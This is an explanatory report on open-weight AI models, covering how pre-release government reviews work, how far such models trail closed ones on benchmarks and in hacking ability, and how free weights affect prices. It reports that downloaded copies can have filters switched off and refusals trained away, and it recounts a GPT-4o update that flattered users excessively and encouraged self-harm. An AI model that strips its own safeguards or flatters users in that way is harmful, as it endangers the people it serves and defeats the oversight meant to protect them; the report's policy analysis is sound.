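# Free release of near-frontier open-weight AI models: economic effects and safety oversight

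## What free release of a near-frontier model means, and what a safety review examines

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own computers and change it. A closed model runs only on machines that its developer or a licensed partner controls, and customers can use it only through an app or a programming interface (API).

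Several developers now give away near-frontier models, meaning models within about a year of the most capable ones the public can use. The best of these trail by only months. If a nearly equal model is free to download, companies that sell access to closed models may have to cut prices or lose customers. Free release also raises a safety question. Governments have begun to test powerful models before release, but they designed the testing around a company's finished flagship product, and an open-weight model soon exists in many copies and altered versions that its developer does not run.

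The best-known near-frontier open-weight models of December 2026 come from China: Kimi from Moonshot AI, GLM from Z.ai, Qwen from Alibaba, and DeepSeek's models. American companies including Nvidia, OpenAI, Google and the start-up Thinking Machines also publish the weights of some models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep their most capable systems closed.

### Weights, tokens and hosts

A model's weights are the billions or trillions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. At one byte each, they would take up 2.8 terabytes, far more than an ordinary personal computer can hold in memory. So even when the download is free, someone has to pay for the machines that run the model.

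Users who run an open-weight model on machines they own or rent are self-hosting. Others buy access from a host, a company that runs the model on its own computers. Developers and hosts both measure and price use in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. K3.1 Pro, the upgraded Kimi that followed in October, can take in a million tokens at once, roughly the length of several novels.

A derivative is a model made by changing another model's weights, for example by training it further or compressing it to run on cheaper machines. K3.1 Pro is a derivative of K3. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with a much larger amount of additional training. Moonshot was working on its own model, but anyone with K3's weights can also train them further, on whatever scale they can afford.

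People often confuse open weights with open source. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that in software and science, open source traditionally means that outsiders get the code, data and methods. Many "open" AI releases include the weights but leave out the training data or the full code, so users can run and alter the model but can't rebuild it from scratch or check what went into it. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Scientific American that this is a reason for organisations to be careful about adopting such models.

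Free access to a chatbot differs from free release of a model's weights. A visitor may pay nothing to use a closed model on a website, but the company keeps the weights, receives every message, and can change the model or close the account whenever it likes. An open-weight model may still cost money per token when a host runs it. Free release can also come with conditions. TechInformed reports that Moonshot published K3's weights under a custom licence. Licence terms are hard to enforce on people who already have the weights, and Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit ban in their licence.

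### From training to modified copies

During training, the developer controls everything, including the training data. This matters more for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because every released copy of the weights contains whatever the developer built into them. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training data for this reason. The developer then runs its own tests. If it dislikes the results, it can still retrain, postpone or shelve the model, since nobody outside has a copy.

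Developers usually offer access through their own service next. Moonshot opened K3.1 Pro to users of its apps and API on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November. In the interim, K3.1 Pro was in practice a closed model. K3 went through the same stage in July, when outside developers could not yet inspect, modify or run the model themselves, as Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) noted. During this time the developer can watch how people use the model and fix problems, and it can still decide to keep the weights private. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) treats such staged release as a safeguard in its own right. However, an interval of under two weeks gives the developer little time to learn from what it sees.

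Then the developer uploads the weights, typically to Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models. K3.1 Pro was there by 5 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Most of the developer's controls work only when the model runs on the developer's own machines, so the developer permanently loses them over downloaded copies.

| Control | On the developer's own service | Once the weights are public |
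| --- | --- | --- |
| Filters on requests and answers | The developer applies them to all traffic | Anyone who runs a copy can switch them off |
| Monitoring and identity checks | The developer can scan requests and check who its customers are | The developer sees only the traffic on its own service |
| Account bans | The user loses access to the model | The user can download a copy or go to a host |
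| Refusals trained into the weights | They apply to every user | Further training can remove them |
| Updates | The developer replaces the model for everyone at once | The developer can publish a new version, but old copies stay as they were |
| Withdrawal | The developer switches the model off | The developer can take down the download page, but existing copies keep working |

Casper and colleagues illustrate the last two rows with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* notes that taking down a download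 page still slows a model's spread.

After publication, the remaining steps happen in no fixed order and mostly out of the developer's sight. People copy the weights and pass them on. Hosts sell access to the model and keep some control over its use, since each decides whether to filter requests, keep logs or ban customers. Users who host the model themselves have no operator overseeing them. People also modify the model. Casper and colleagues report that there are thousands of open-weight text models trained specifically to disable safeguards. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while adapting it, and standard tests often failed to detect the change.

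### What openness is good for

The benefits come from the same loss of control. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to send patient records to an AI company. It can also address Landay's worry that a model of unknown origin might "phone home" with data by disconnecting those machines from the internet. Someone who uses the model through a hosting company can't do this, and has to trust that company as well. A company can train the model on its own documents or for a narrow task, more extensively than the seller of a closed model may allow. It can also keep the exact version it has built on for as long as it likes, because no supplier can retire it or shut off access.

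Open weights also benefit researchers, who can study a model's inner workings and try to break its safeguards without asking permission. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 with making independent safety research on a near-frontier model possible. The UK AI Security Institute, which focuses on AI risks, calls open-weight systems "the lifeblood of open research and innovation in AI" and says they reduce market concentration.

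Developers have reasons to give weights away. Three days after unveiling K3, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that publishing the weights lets the model run on computing capacity other companies have built, which is valuable to a Chinese firm that American export controls keep short of advanced chips. Moonshot can still sell its own service.

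### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm that a release makes possible beyond what existing models and tools already allow. Moonshot said it cut the cyberattack material from K3.1 Pro's training data so that the release would not extend what freely available models can do. Constantin reports that on Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks, a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5%, and DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash solved 85.7%. By this one measure, the released model gave attackers no more capability than they could already get from DeepSeek, while the uncut version would have exceeded DeepSeek's score by about five percentage points.

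How large a step K3.1 Pro appears to be depends heavily on which model it is compared with. K3 had solved only 33.3% of the same tasks, so if K3 had been the best model available for download, K3.1 Pro would have looked like a very large step. Much of the policy argument over open weights is about which comparison is right.

### What a pre-release review examines

A model's developer is always the first to test it, and often the only one. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI systems still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they choose. A pre-release review is meant to provide a second opinion by having a government or another outside body test the model before the public gets it.

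In Britain, the AI Security Institute tests models. In the United States, a small centre in the Commerce Department has done this. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until recently and is now CAISSI. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. As of early November 2026, it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

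*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a White House executive order of 2 June 2026, sets up a voluntary American review of AI models' hacking abilities. Agencies develop a classified set of tests for advanced cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before it plans to release it to other trusted partners. The order's section on these reviews does not mention biological weapons, the other danger that safety researchers most often want tested.

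The reviewers have no formal power to delay a release, because the order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. Developers still face some pressure to undergo review. Ramkumar (2026) reported in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that industry executives said skipping it would be risky, and that OpenAI held back its latest tools while officials completed the framework.

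A joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 illustrates what the testing involves. CAISI (2026) published it on 23 July, a week after K3's launch and four days before the planned release of its weights. The testers asked K3 to turn 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser, into working attacks, and to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 did significantly worse than the best closed American models but better than GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model in this field. The testers also found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. These results were useful to have before the weights came out, but anyone could already use K3 through Moonshot's service, and the assessment gave neither government a way to stop a Chinese company from publishing the weights.

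### Three possible gaps

The suspicion that reviews of this kind miss downloadable models combines three claims. Each could be true without the others, and a government could close one gap and leave the other two open.

*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the American framework for testing AI models exempts open-weight models, citing three unnamed people familiar with it. Eight days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (2026) reported that the White House was preparing to include powerful open-weight models. Outsiders have had trouble checking these reports. The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and the administration declined to release key documents about it around the start of November,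 according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Another possible gap is that the version under review is not the version people later run. The UK AI Security Institute points out that testers who only send a model requests and read its answers can't assess what it could do after someone modifies it. It recommends that auditors get full access to the weights and retrain the model as an attacker would, to find the worst case. That would help with modifications that take little computing power, such as removing refusals, but those that take a lot are harder to anticipate. K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot built from K3's weights, scored more than twice as high as K3 on the company's test of exploiting software flaws, only three months after the British and American assessment. Few others had the computing power to do this, but no test of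 K3 as it stood in July would have measured the result.

Finally, the capability threshold may exclude near-frontier models. According to press accounts of the American framework, including Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), it covers closed American models with "state-of-the-art" hacking ability. If that phrase means the best at the time, the threshold rises whenever a more capable model appears, and a model that stays six months behind never reaches it, however dangerous it becomes. The same model would eventually cross a fixed threshold. This matters because a weaker model that anyone can run unmonitored may do more damage than a stronger one protected by monitoring and account bans. The executive order leaves the choice of threshold to the director of the National Security Agency, and because the tests are classified, outsiders can't tell which kind is in use.

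## Benchmark comparisons: how far open-weight models trail closed ones

The claim that the best open-weight models trail closed ones by only months rests on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that researchers give to many models. The lag is the time between a closed model's release and that of the first open-weight model to match it on a given measure. Estimates published in 2026 range from about two to ten months, partly because the lag varies between models and skills, and partly because people measure it differently.

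### From scores to months

The simplest way to calculate the lag at release uses only scores and release dates. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. For each major open-weight model, Raschka counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high to when the open model's weights came out. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November.

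By 3 December, when Raschka wrote, no better open-weight model had appeared, and the lag had grown to 93 days. The 64 days measure how long Moonshot took to catch up, and the 93 days measure how dated the best downloadable model was by then. The catch-up time falls to 52 days if it ends on 23 October, when Moonshot opened the model on its own service. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 175 days behind Claude Fable 5 when Amazon released the weights on 1 December. Earlier lags at release show no steady trend: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3.

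The choice of index also matters, even when the same company publishes both. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that K3.1 Pro scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index in October, two points ahead of Fable 5.1 and behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58.

The time lag that a gap in points represents depends on when closed models made their gains. Scores on the Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, illustrate this. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 came out on 7 April 2026 with 149.94 points, just under the 150.00 of OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then exactly eight months old. Kimi K2.6 followed on 20 April with 151.60, a level that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed in November 2025. Measured against these two closed models, GLM-5.1 was eight months behind and K2.6 was five, although only 1.7 points separated them. Three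 days after K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which widened the gap between K2.6 and OpenAI's best model from 6.1 to 7.8 points, while K2.6's lag in time grew by only those three days.

Differences as small as 0.06 points are well within the error of such an index, so Epoch AI uses a looser rule. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. It counted the two models as level if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of many random resamples of the benchmark results. The lag averaged four months, and the score gap averaged 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. Requiring the open-weight model to score higher outright would have raised the lag to six months.

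That two-month difference between rules is larger than the change Epoch AI reported over time. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2023 at three months and about 7 points. Eight points is roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, a gain that took OpenAI more than eight months.

Composite scores of this kind use a statistical model borrowed from school testing. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the version used by CAISI, the American centre. Each AI model has a capability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of success is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), which is one half when capability equals difficulty. CAISI fitted these numbers to results from 35 models on 15 benchmarks, and scaled them so that a 400-point increase in capability multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. It found GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, about level with OpenAI's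 GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. The formula gives each model only one capability number, so it can't represent a model that is unusually strong at one kind of work and weak at another.

A lag can also be converted into a difference in ability if one knows how fast closed models are improving. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) estimated the open-weight lag at about 4.4 months, using data from METR, an evaluator that measures the length of task, in human working time, at which a model fails half the time. This task length was doubling every 5.5 months for closed models, so the best closed model could handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as the best open-weight model could. If the task length for closed models doubled every three months, the same lag would mean tasks almost three times as long.

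Older benchmarks eventually stop distinguishing between models. On three mathematics tests in CAISI's assessment, GLM-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview all scored between 95% and 100%. To account for differences in difficulty, the research firm SemiAnalysis set the best result of each era to 100 and scored other models relative to it. This makes eras easier to compare, but the size of the gap still depends on which tests the analyst picks.

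### The lag in hacking ability

The American pre-release review deals with hacking, so the lag in hacking skill is more useful to it than a general average. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first public estimate of this lag, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The paper covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two candidates for the most capable open-weight hacking model when released.

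AISI first gave the models 70 narrow tasks, each testing a specific skill such as attacking a website, breaking weak cryptography or working out what a compiled program does. Eighteen were suitable for a technical person with little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and eight for an expert with at least ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens for each. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

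The other test was the 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that the British and American testers later gave to Kimi K3. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. On average it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking.

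AISI's headline lag of 4 to 7 months comes from GLM-5.2's results on two kinds of test, narrow tasks and simulated networks, and isn't a margin of error around one measurement. AISI regards the network result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than tasks. The networks also lacked active defenders and most of the security tools a well-run company would have.

AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The gap seems to have narrowed, although the earlier figure comes from internal tests and the new one from only two models. AISI thinks it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, since it made no special effort to find the best settings and prompts for them.

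Cost may be a bigger omission. AISI gave every model the same number of attempts, though their prices differed widely. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI also compared costs on narrow tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 $6.12. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro 28 cents, so an attacker could do more than 40 such tasks with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus 4.5. On an equal budget, the cheaper models could have made many more attempts, and the lag might have been shorter.

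CAISI separately ran a different set of hacking tests on GLM-5.2 and also found it similar to Opus 4.6. Excluding AISI's network test, the two government bodies therefore agree that this one model lags by about four months in hacking. CAISI's estimate of its lag in overall capability was two months longer.

Two stronger open-weight models followed, Kimi K3 in July and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in August. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a hacking version of Epoch AI's index and placed GLM-5.3 at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which lists the group's estimates, dates Barry's to 16 October 2026. Barry and AISI used different tests and counting rules, so their figures don't show that the gap widened over the summer. Barry's estimate does suggest that open-weight models still trailed closed ones in hacking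 in the autumn.

### Public and held-out tests

A comparison of 17 benchmarks found that open-weight models in 2026 trailed closed ones by 4 to 6 months on the nine public benchmarks and by 8 to 10 months on the eight private ones. The lag is the time between a closed model first passing a score threshold and an open-weight model passing the same one, with thresholds typically set five percentage points apart. Private benchmarks keep their questions secret so that developers can't train for them, as they can with public ones.

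That comparison has three weaknesses. Some of the private tests were not fully private. Testers often run open-weight models through outside hosts to keep the questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. All three benchmarks in the "reasoning" category were private, so the effect of secrecy on scores is hard to separate from the effect of subject matter.

A table that Amazon (2026) published with Ergo gives more recent scores. On DeepSWE, a public test of software engineering, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 71.3. On AI SWE, a held-out software test that Amazon built from work in its own businesses, Kimi scored 58.6 and Opus scored 85.3. A customer who saw only the DeepSWE scores would pick Kimi, but would probably pick Opus after seeing the AI SWE scores.

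| Test | Questions | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Ergo | Opus 5.5 | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSWE | Public | 77.9 | 74.2 | 71.3 | 69.2 |
| AutomationBench-AA | Public | 73.3 | 70.0 | 69.5 | 47.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Public | 63.3 | 46.2 | 65.2 | 13.1 |
| FrontierSWE v2 | Public | 29.3 | 31.5 | 62.3 | 9.3 |
| ProgramBench | Public | 24.1 | 23.5 | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| AI SWE | Held out | 58.6 | 65.4 | 85.3 | 55.3 |
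| Code Quality | Held out | 28.1 | 32.1 | 49.6 | 22.4 |
| Ultra Long Horizon | Held out | 13.1 | 20.5 | 60.1 | 7.3 |

Amazon ran most of these tests itself and sells Ergo, which competes with Kimi. The AutomationBench-AA results come from an independent leaderboard, as do Opus 5.5's scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and FrontierSWE v2. Ergo beats Kimi on all three held-out tests but on only one of the five public ones in the table. That may be because Kimi's public scores are inflated, or because Amazon developed Ergo for the kind of work its held-out tests measure, even if it kept the exact tasks out of training. Outsiders can't check because the tasks are private. Amazon's interest in making Kimi look weaker than Ergo doesn't obviously explain why Opus 5.5 beats both by so much.

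The 27-point gap on AI SWE represents only months of progress. Kimi scored slightly higher on that test than GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released on 23 April. If no earlier closed model had done better than GPT-5.5, Kimi was at most about six and a half months behind when its weights came out in November. The same bound holds on Ultra Long Horizon, where Kimi trails Opus 5.5 by 47 points. The gaps are large because the leading closed models improved so much on these tasks in about half a year.

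### Why the gap varies so much

One explanation is that open-weight developers train their models towards public tests, either deliberately or by accidentally letting test material into the training data. Epoch AI thinks it plausible that they pursue high public scores more aggressively than closed labs do. Amazon's results give this some support. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Kimi leads GPT-5.5 by 50 points and nearly ties with Opus 5.5, but on AI SWE it leads GPT-5.5 by only three points.

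CAISI, which doesn't sell models, found something similar with GLM-5.2. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public software test, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.0%. On PortBench, a non-public test in which models rewrite a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%. The gap is wider on PortBench even when the scores are converted to odds, which adjusts for the tendency of scores to bunch near the top of a scale. GPT-5.5's odds were about 1.4 times GLM-5.2's on the public test and 5 times on the private one. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability lay between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI's own test placed it significantly below the older Opus 4.6.

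Training towards tests can't be the whole explanation, though. Kimi also does badly on some public benchmarks, such as ProgramBench, where it scores 24.1 to Opus 5.5's 68.8. Closed models can also score lower on Amazon's AI SWE than on DeepSWE. Kimi and Claude Opus 4.8, a closed model of the previous generation, both drop 19.3 points, and GPT-5.5 drops about 14. Only the newest closed models do better on AI SWE. GPT-5.5 and its successor GPT-6 Astra score almost the same on DeepSWE (69.2 and 71.2) but are 25 points apart on AI SWE. So part of the reversal arises because DeepSWE is poor at measuring whatever the newest closed models have improved at.

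Long tasks are a likely candidate for that improvement. Kimi's worst result in the table is on Ultra Long Horizon, and GLM-5.2 did worse on AISI's long network attack than on its short tasks. Z.ai's own figures for GLM-5.3, relayed by the Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen, also suggest a weakness on long tasks. In a timed test, the model completed 105 attack-development tasks in two hours and 130 in six. Mythos 5, a version of Claude Fable 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations, completed 181 and 247. GLM-5.3 therefore added 25 tasks in the last four hours, while Mythos 5 added 66.

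Those later tasks were presumably also harder, so the test doesn't measure stamina alone. AISI's result for GLM-5.2 has the same problem, since the model may have stalled at step 11 because it lacked a particular hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. Mozilla's estimate is some evidence that open models aren't especially weak on long tasks. It uses METR's data, which measure task length directly, and the resulting lag of 4.4 months is no longer than the general estimates. However, Mozilla published it before K3.1 Pro and Opus 5.5 came out. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs could pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users, which might help most with the messy work that companies do. None of the benchmark results test this forecast.

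The choice of task matters even among public tests. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 narrowly beat Mythos 5, by 84.5% to 83.8%, on CyberGym, a test of detecting software flaws. On ExploitBench, where a model has to turn known flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. Finding flaws and exploiting them are different skills, and a reader who saw only the CyberGym result would think that Z.ai had caught up. The scores come from Z.ai, which had no reason to advertise the weaker one.

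Researchers could test these explanations cleanly by using tasks of the same type, length and difficulty and publishing only half of them. None of the comparisons above does this, so they can't show how much of the gap comes from test preparation and how much from a real weakness. They do give enough reason to distrust a claim of parity based on public scores alone, especially when the scores come from the developer.

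### How much time defenders have

AISI calls the lag a "preparation time" for defenders, because people with access to the best closed models can use them to find and fix weaknesses before similar capability becomes available without the same safeguards. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that similarly capable models had arrived, and that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete attacks without human help. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai.

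The recent hacking estimates suggest that regulators should plan for roughly four to seven months between a new capability appearing in closed models and appearing in a downloadable one. They should lean towards the short end, because a defender's time runs out when the first open-weight model acquires the dangerous skill, even if others take longer. K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind on a general index. Defenders also need access to the closed model, and a water company that can't use it gets little benefit from the head start.

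These lags all describe gaps that open-weight developers have already closed, so they can't establish when an open-weight model will match today's best closed model. AISI warned in July that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would reproduce the large jumps in hacking ability seen in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April. The wait could be shorter if developers find a new training method, or longer if they run short of computing power.

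A lag also doesn't measure how dangerous the trailing model is. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) found that GLM-5.3 could build attacks on six recent releases of Firefox for about $1,000 each. It worked from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. Barry had just placed this model six to seven months behind the best closed ones, so a review threshold that rises with the best models could miss it.

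The gap between open and closed developers is probably larger than any of these estimates, because laboratories have models they haven't released. Raschka and Epoch AI both make this point about their own figures. A laboratory may have reached a given score months before it sold a model with that score. Those months give the public more time to prepare only if the laboratory warns defenders or lets them work with the model before release. Otherwise, defenders start preparing when everyone else learns what the model can do.

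## Price records and economic theory: what free weights do to AI prices

An open-weight model that matches a closed model from a few months ago gives customers an alternative they can buy from any company with enough machines to run it, not just the one that developed it. Economic theory makes fairly definite predictions about how this should affect prices, but the price lists published since January 2025 only partly match them.

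### What theory predicts

When several hosts download the same weights and sell access to them, their products are nearly identical, so a host that charges well above its running costs will lose customers to one that charges slightly less. In the textbook model, called Bertrand competition, hosts undercut each other until the price equals the cost of serving one more request. Real hosts must also recover what they spent on machines, and some can charge extra for speed, reliability or privacy. But none has to recover the cost of training the model, because someone else paid it.

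Even a competitor accepts this. In Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models* (2026), the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes open-weight models without dangerous capabilities as a public good that costs only the computing power needed to run it. Solvimon's *Kimi K3 pricing vs the frontier* (2026) points out that this computing power isn't any cheaper for an open model than for a closed one of similar size. Open weights therefore remove the seller's margin and leave the cost. (Solvimon sells billing software to companies that resell AI.)

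Self-hosting an open model often costs more than it seems to. A company that rents machines around the clock pays the same whether they are busy or idle, so if it uses them a tenth of the time, each token costs ten times as much as at full use. A host that pools requests from many customers can keep its machines busier. For most buyers, the realistic alternative to a closed model is therefore an open model at the price a host charges.

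A closed developer can then charge at most the hosted price of the best open-weight alternative, plus whatever its own model's higher quality is worth to the buyer. If a host charges $2 for a job and the closed model's better work is worth another $3, the customer will pay up to $5. That extra value is close to zero for a company that sorts routine emails, and may be very large for a bank that repairs its payment software. The extra value also includes whatever the customer saves by not switching models. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, argues that benchmark leads fade within six to 12 months but switching costs don't, because customers have built Anthropic's coding tool into their software pipelines and compliance procedures.

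A free rival needn't lower every price. A developer can cut its price to keep the customers who care least about quality, or let them go and keep charging the others the old price. Makers of branded drugs have sometimes raised prices after cheap generic versions arrived. An AI developer that sells several models can do both. So the theory predicts large price cuts on cheaper models, where open-weight substitutes are good enough, and smaller cuts on top models.

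The prices of one outside host, Doubleword, fit the first part of the theory for an older model but not for a newer one. Doubleword sells Kimi K2.6 for $0.66 per million input tokens and $3.41 per million output tokens, while Moonshot charged $0.95 and $4. For immediate answers from the much larger K3, Doubleword's *Kimi K3* lists $3 and $15, the same prices Moonshot lists on its product site (Kimi, 2026). Doubleword undercuts Moonshot on K3 only for customers who can wait up to a day, charging them $1.50 and $7.50, compared with $1.80 and $9 for Moonshot's equivalent service.

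K3 may cost about that much to run. Competition may also be weaker than for K2.6, because fewer hosts can run a model with 2.8 trillion weights. One host's prices are limited evidence, but they suggest that publishing the weights of a very large model doesn't automatically lead many sellers to undercut the developer.

### Why companies give weights away

A company can afford to give away an expensive model if that helps it sell something else. Economists call two products complements when people use them together, as with printers and ink. When one becomes cheaper, demand for the other rises. Running a model takes chips, data centres and engineers, so companies that supply them can profit from free models.

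The clearest case is Amazon, which released Ergo on 1 December 2026 and charges $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens to run it. *Amazon is entering the AI price wars* (Fried, 2026) points out that Amazon, unlike a company that only makes models, can give one away and still make money running it. *Amazon launches Ergo* (Paul, 2026) reports that users may run, change and redistribute Ergo free of charge, including in commercial products, if they follow Amazon's acceptable-use policy. Rival cloud companies can therefore sell Ergo too.

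Amazon still has an advantage over other companies that host Ergo, because customers who take the weights elsewhere lose access to Amazon's chips. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) relays a TechCrunch report that Amazon optimised the model for its own chips, and that it was unclear how easily others could run it at first. The fastest version generates up to 2,200 tokens a second, against just over 400 for the standard one. Millward (2026), in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*, reports that this version runs on a new Amazon chip and is in limited preview, and that Amazon has yet to announce its price.

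Matt Wood, chief AI and technology officer of Amazon's cloud business, gave Fried another reason. Many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, and Wood saw a gap for a capable one from a trusted American organisation. Ergo may also strengthen Amazon's position with Anthropic, whose models Amazon resells, because Amazon needs Anthropic less for customers who are content with Ergo. Amazon has said it will keep offering Anthropic's models.

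Nvidia's reasons are similar. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* explains that Nvidia can offer powerful open models cheaply because its main aim is to sell more chips, and that this could put pressure on Anthropic's prices. A chip company gains from cheap models as long as they run on its chips.

K3 is harder to explain this way because Moonshot has no cloud business or chips to sell. Its income comes from running Kimi for customers, through the API and subscriptions that cost $19 to $199 a month. Publishing the weights let other hosts compete for that income. But Moonshot couldn't serve all the demand anyway, so it lost little when customers it had to turn away went to another host, and they might return for the next version. Free weights also bring attention, which a young company needs to raise money. Interconnects argues that Chinese open-weight developers depend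 on appearing to keep up with the best closed models, because investors and users respond to it.

Moonshot has also used licences to get something back from large commercial users. Its July 2025 licence for the original Kimi K2 allowed free commercial use, but any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue had to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently. This costs the commercial user little and advertises Moonshot. A developer could also charge large hosts a fee. Those hosts would all have to pass the fee on, so the price of using a "free" model would again help pay for its training.

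### Token prices and the cost of a finished task

Token prices are easy to compare but can be badly misleading, because models use different numbers of tokens for the same work and fail at different rates. A customer who wants work done should compare

cost per finished task = token price × tokens used per attempt ÷ success rate.

Dividing by the success rate accounts for repeated attempts. A model that succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average, if each attempt has the same chance of success.

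Kimi K3 launched at roughly the same token prices as OpenAI's GPT-5.6, but Artificial Analysis found that it used far more tokens, which made comparable tasks 50% to 70% more expensive. Solvimon applied this finding to a customer with 30 million input and 30 million output tokens a month. The bill at K3's list price would be $540, but the effective cost was about $810 to $920 after adjusting for the extra tokens K3 needs to do the same work as GPT-5.6.

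Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.8 at $5 and $25 and Claude Fable 5 at $10 and $50, so K3 costs 60% as much per token as Opus 4.8 and 30% as much as Fable 5. K3 therefore costs more per finished task than Opus 4.8 if it uses more than 1.7 times as many tokens, and more than Fable 5 if it uses more than 3.3 times as many.

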